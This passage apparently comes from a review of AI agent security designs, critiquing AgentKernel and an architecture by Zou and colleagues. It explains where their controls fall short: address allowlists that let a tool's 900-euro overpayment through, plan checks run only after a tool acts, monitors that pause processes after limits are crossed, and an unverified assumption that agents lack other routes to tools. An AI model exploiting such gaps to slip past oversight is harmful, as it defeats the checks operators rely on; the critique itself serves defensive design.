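A list of allowed addresses doesn't restrict what a request contains. If the first phase approves 90 euros and a fault in the tool then sends 900, the connection is still allowed because the address is on the list. AgentKernel compares the agent's plan with a record of what happened only after the tool has run, which is too late to stop the payment. To prevent the overpayment, whatever sends the request must compare the final amount with the approved one, which a permit tied to the exact arguments makes possible.

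Zou and colleagues present an architecture and a security argument for it, without experiments or machine-checked proofs. They claim that no process started by a tool can go beyond its list, but they also say the system pauses processes that do. The claim holds only if the Linux kernel refuses the action before the pause, since AgentSentinel's results show how much can happen before a monitor reacts. They also assume that the agent has no other route to its tools, and leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure this.
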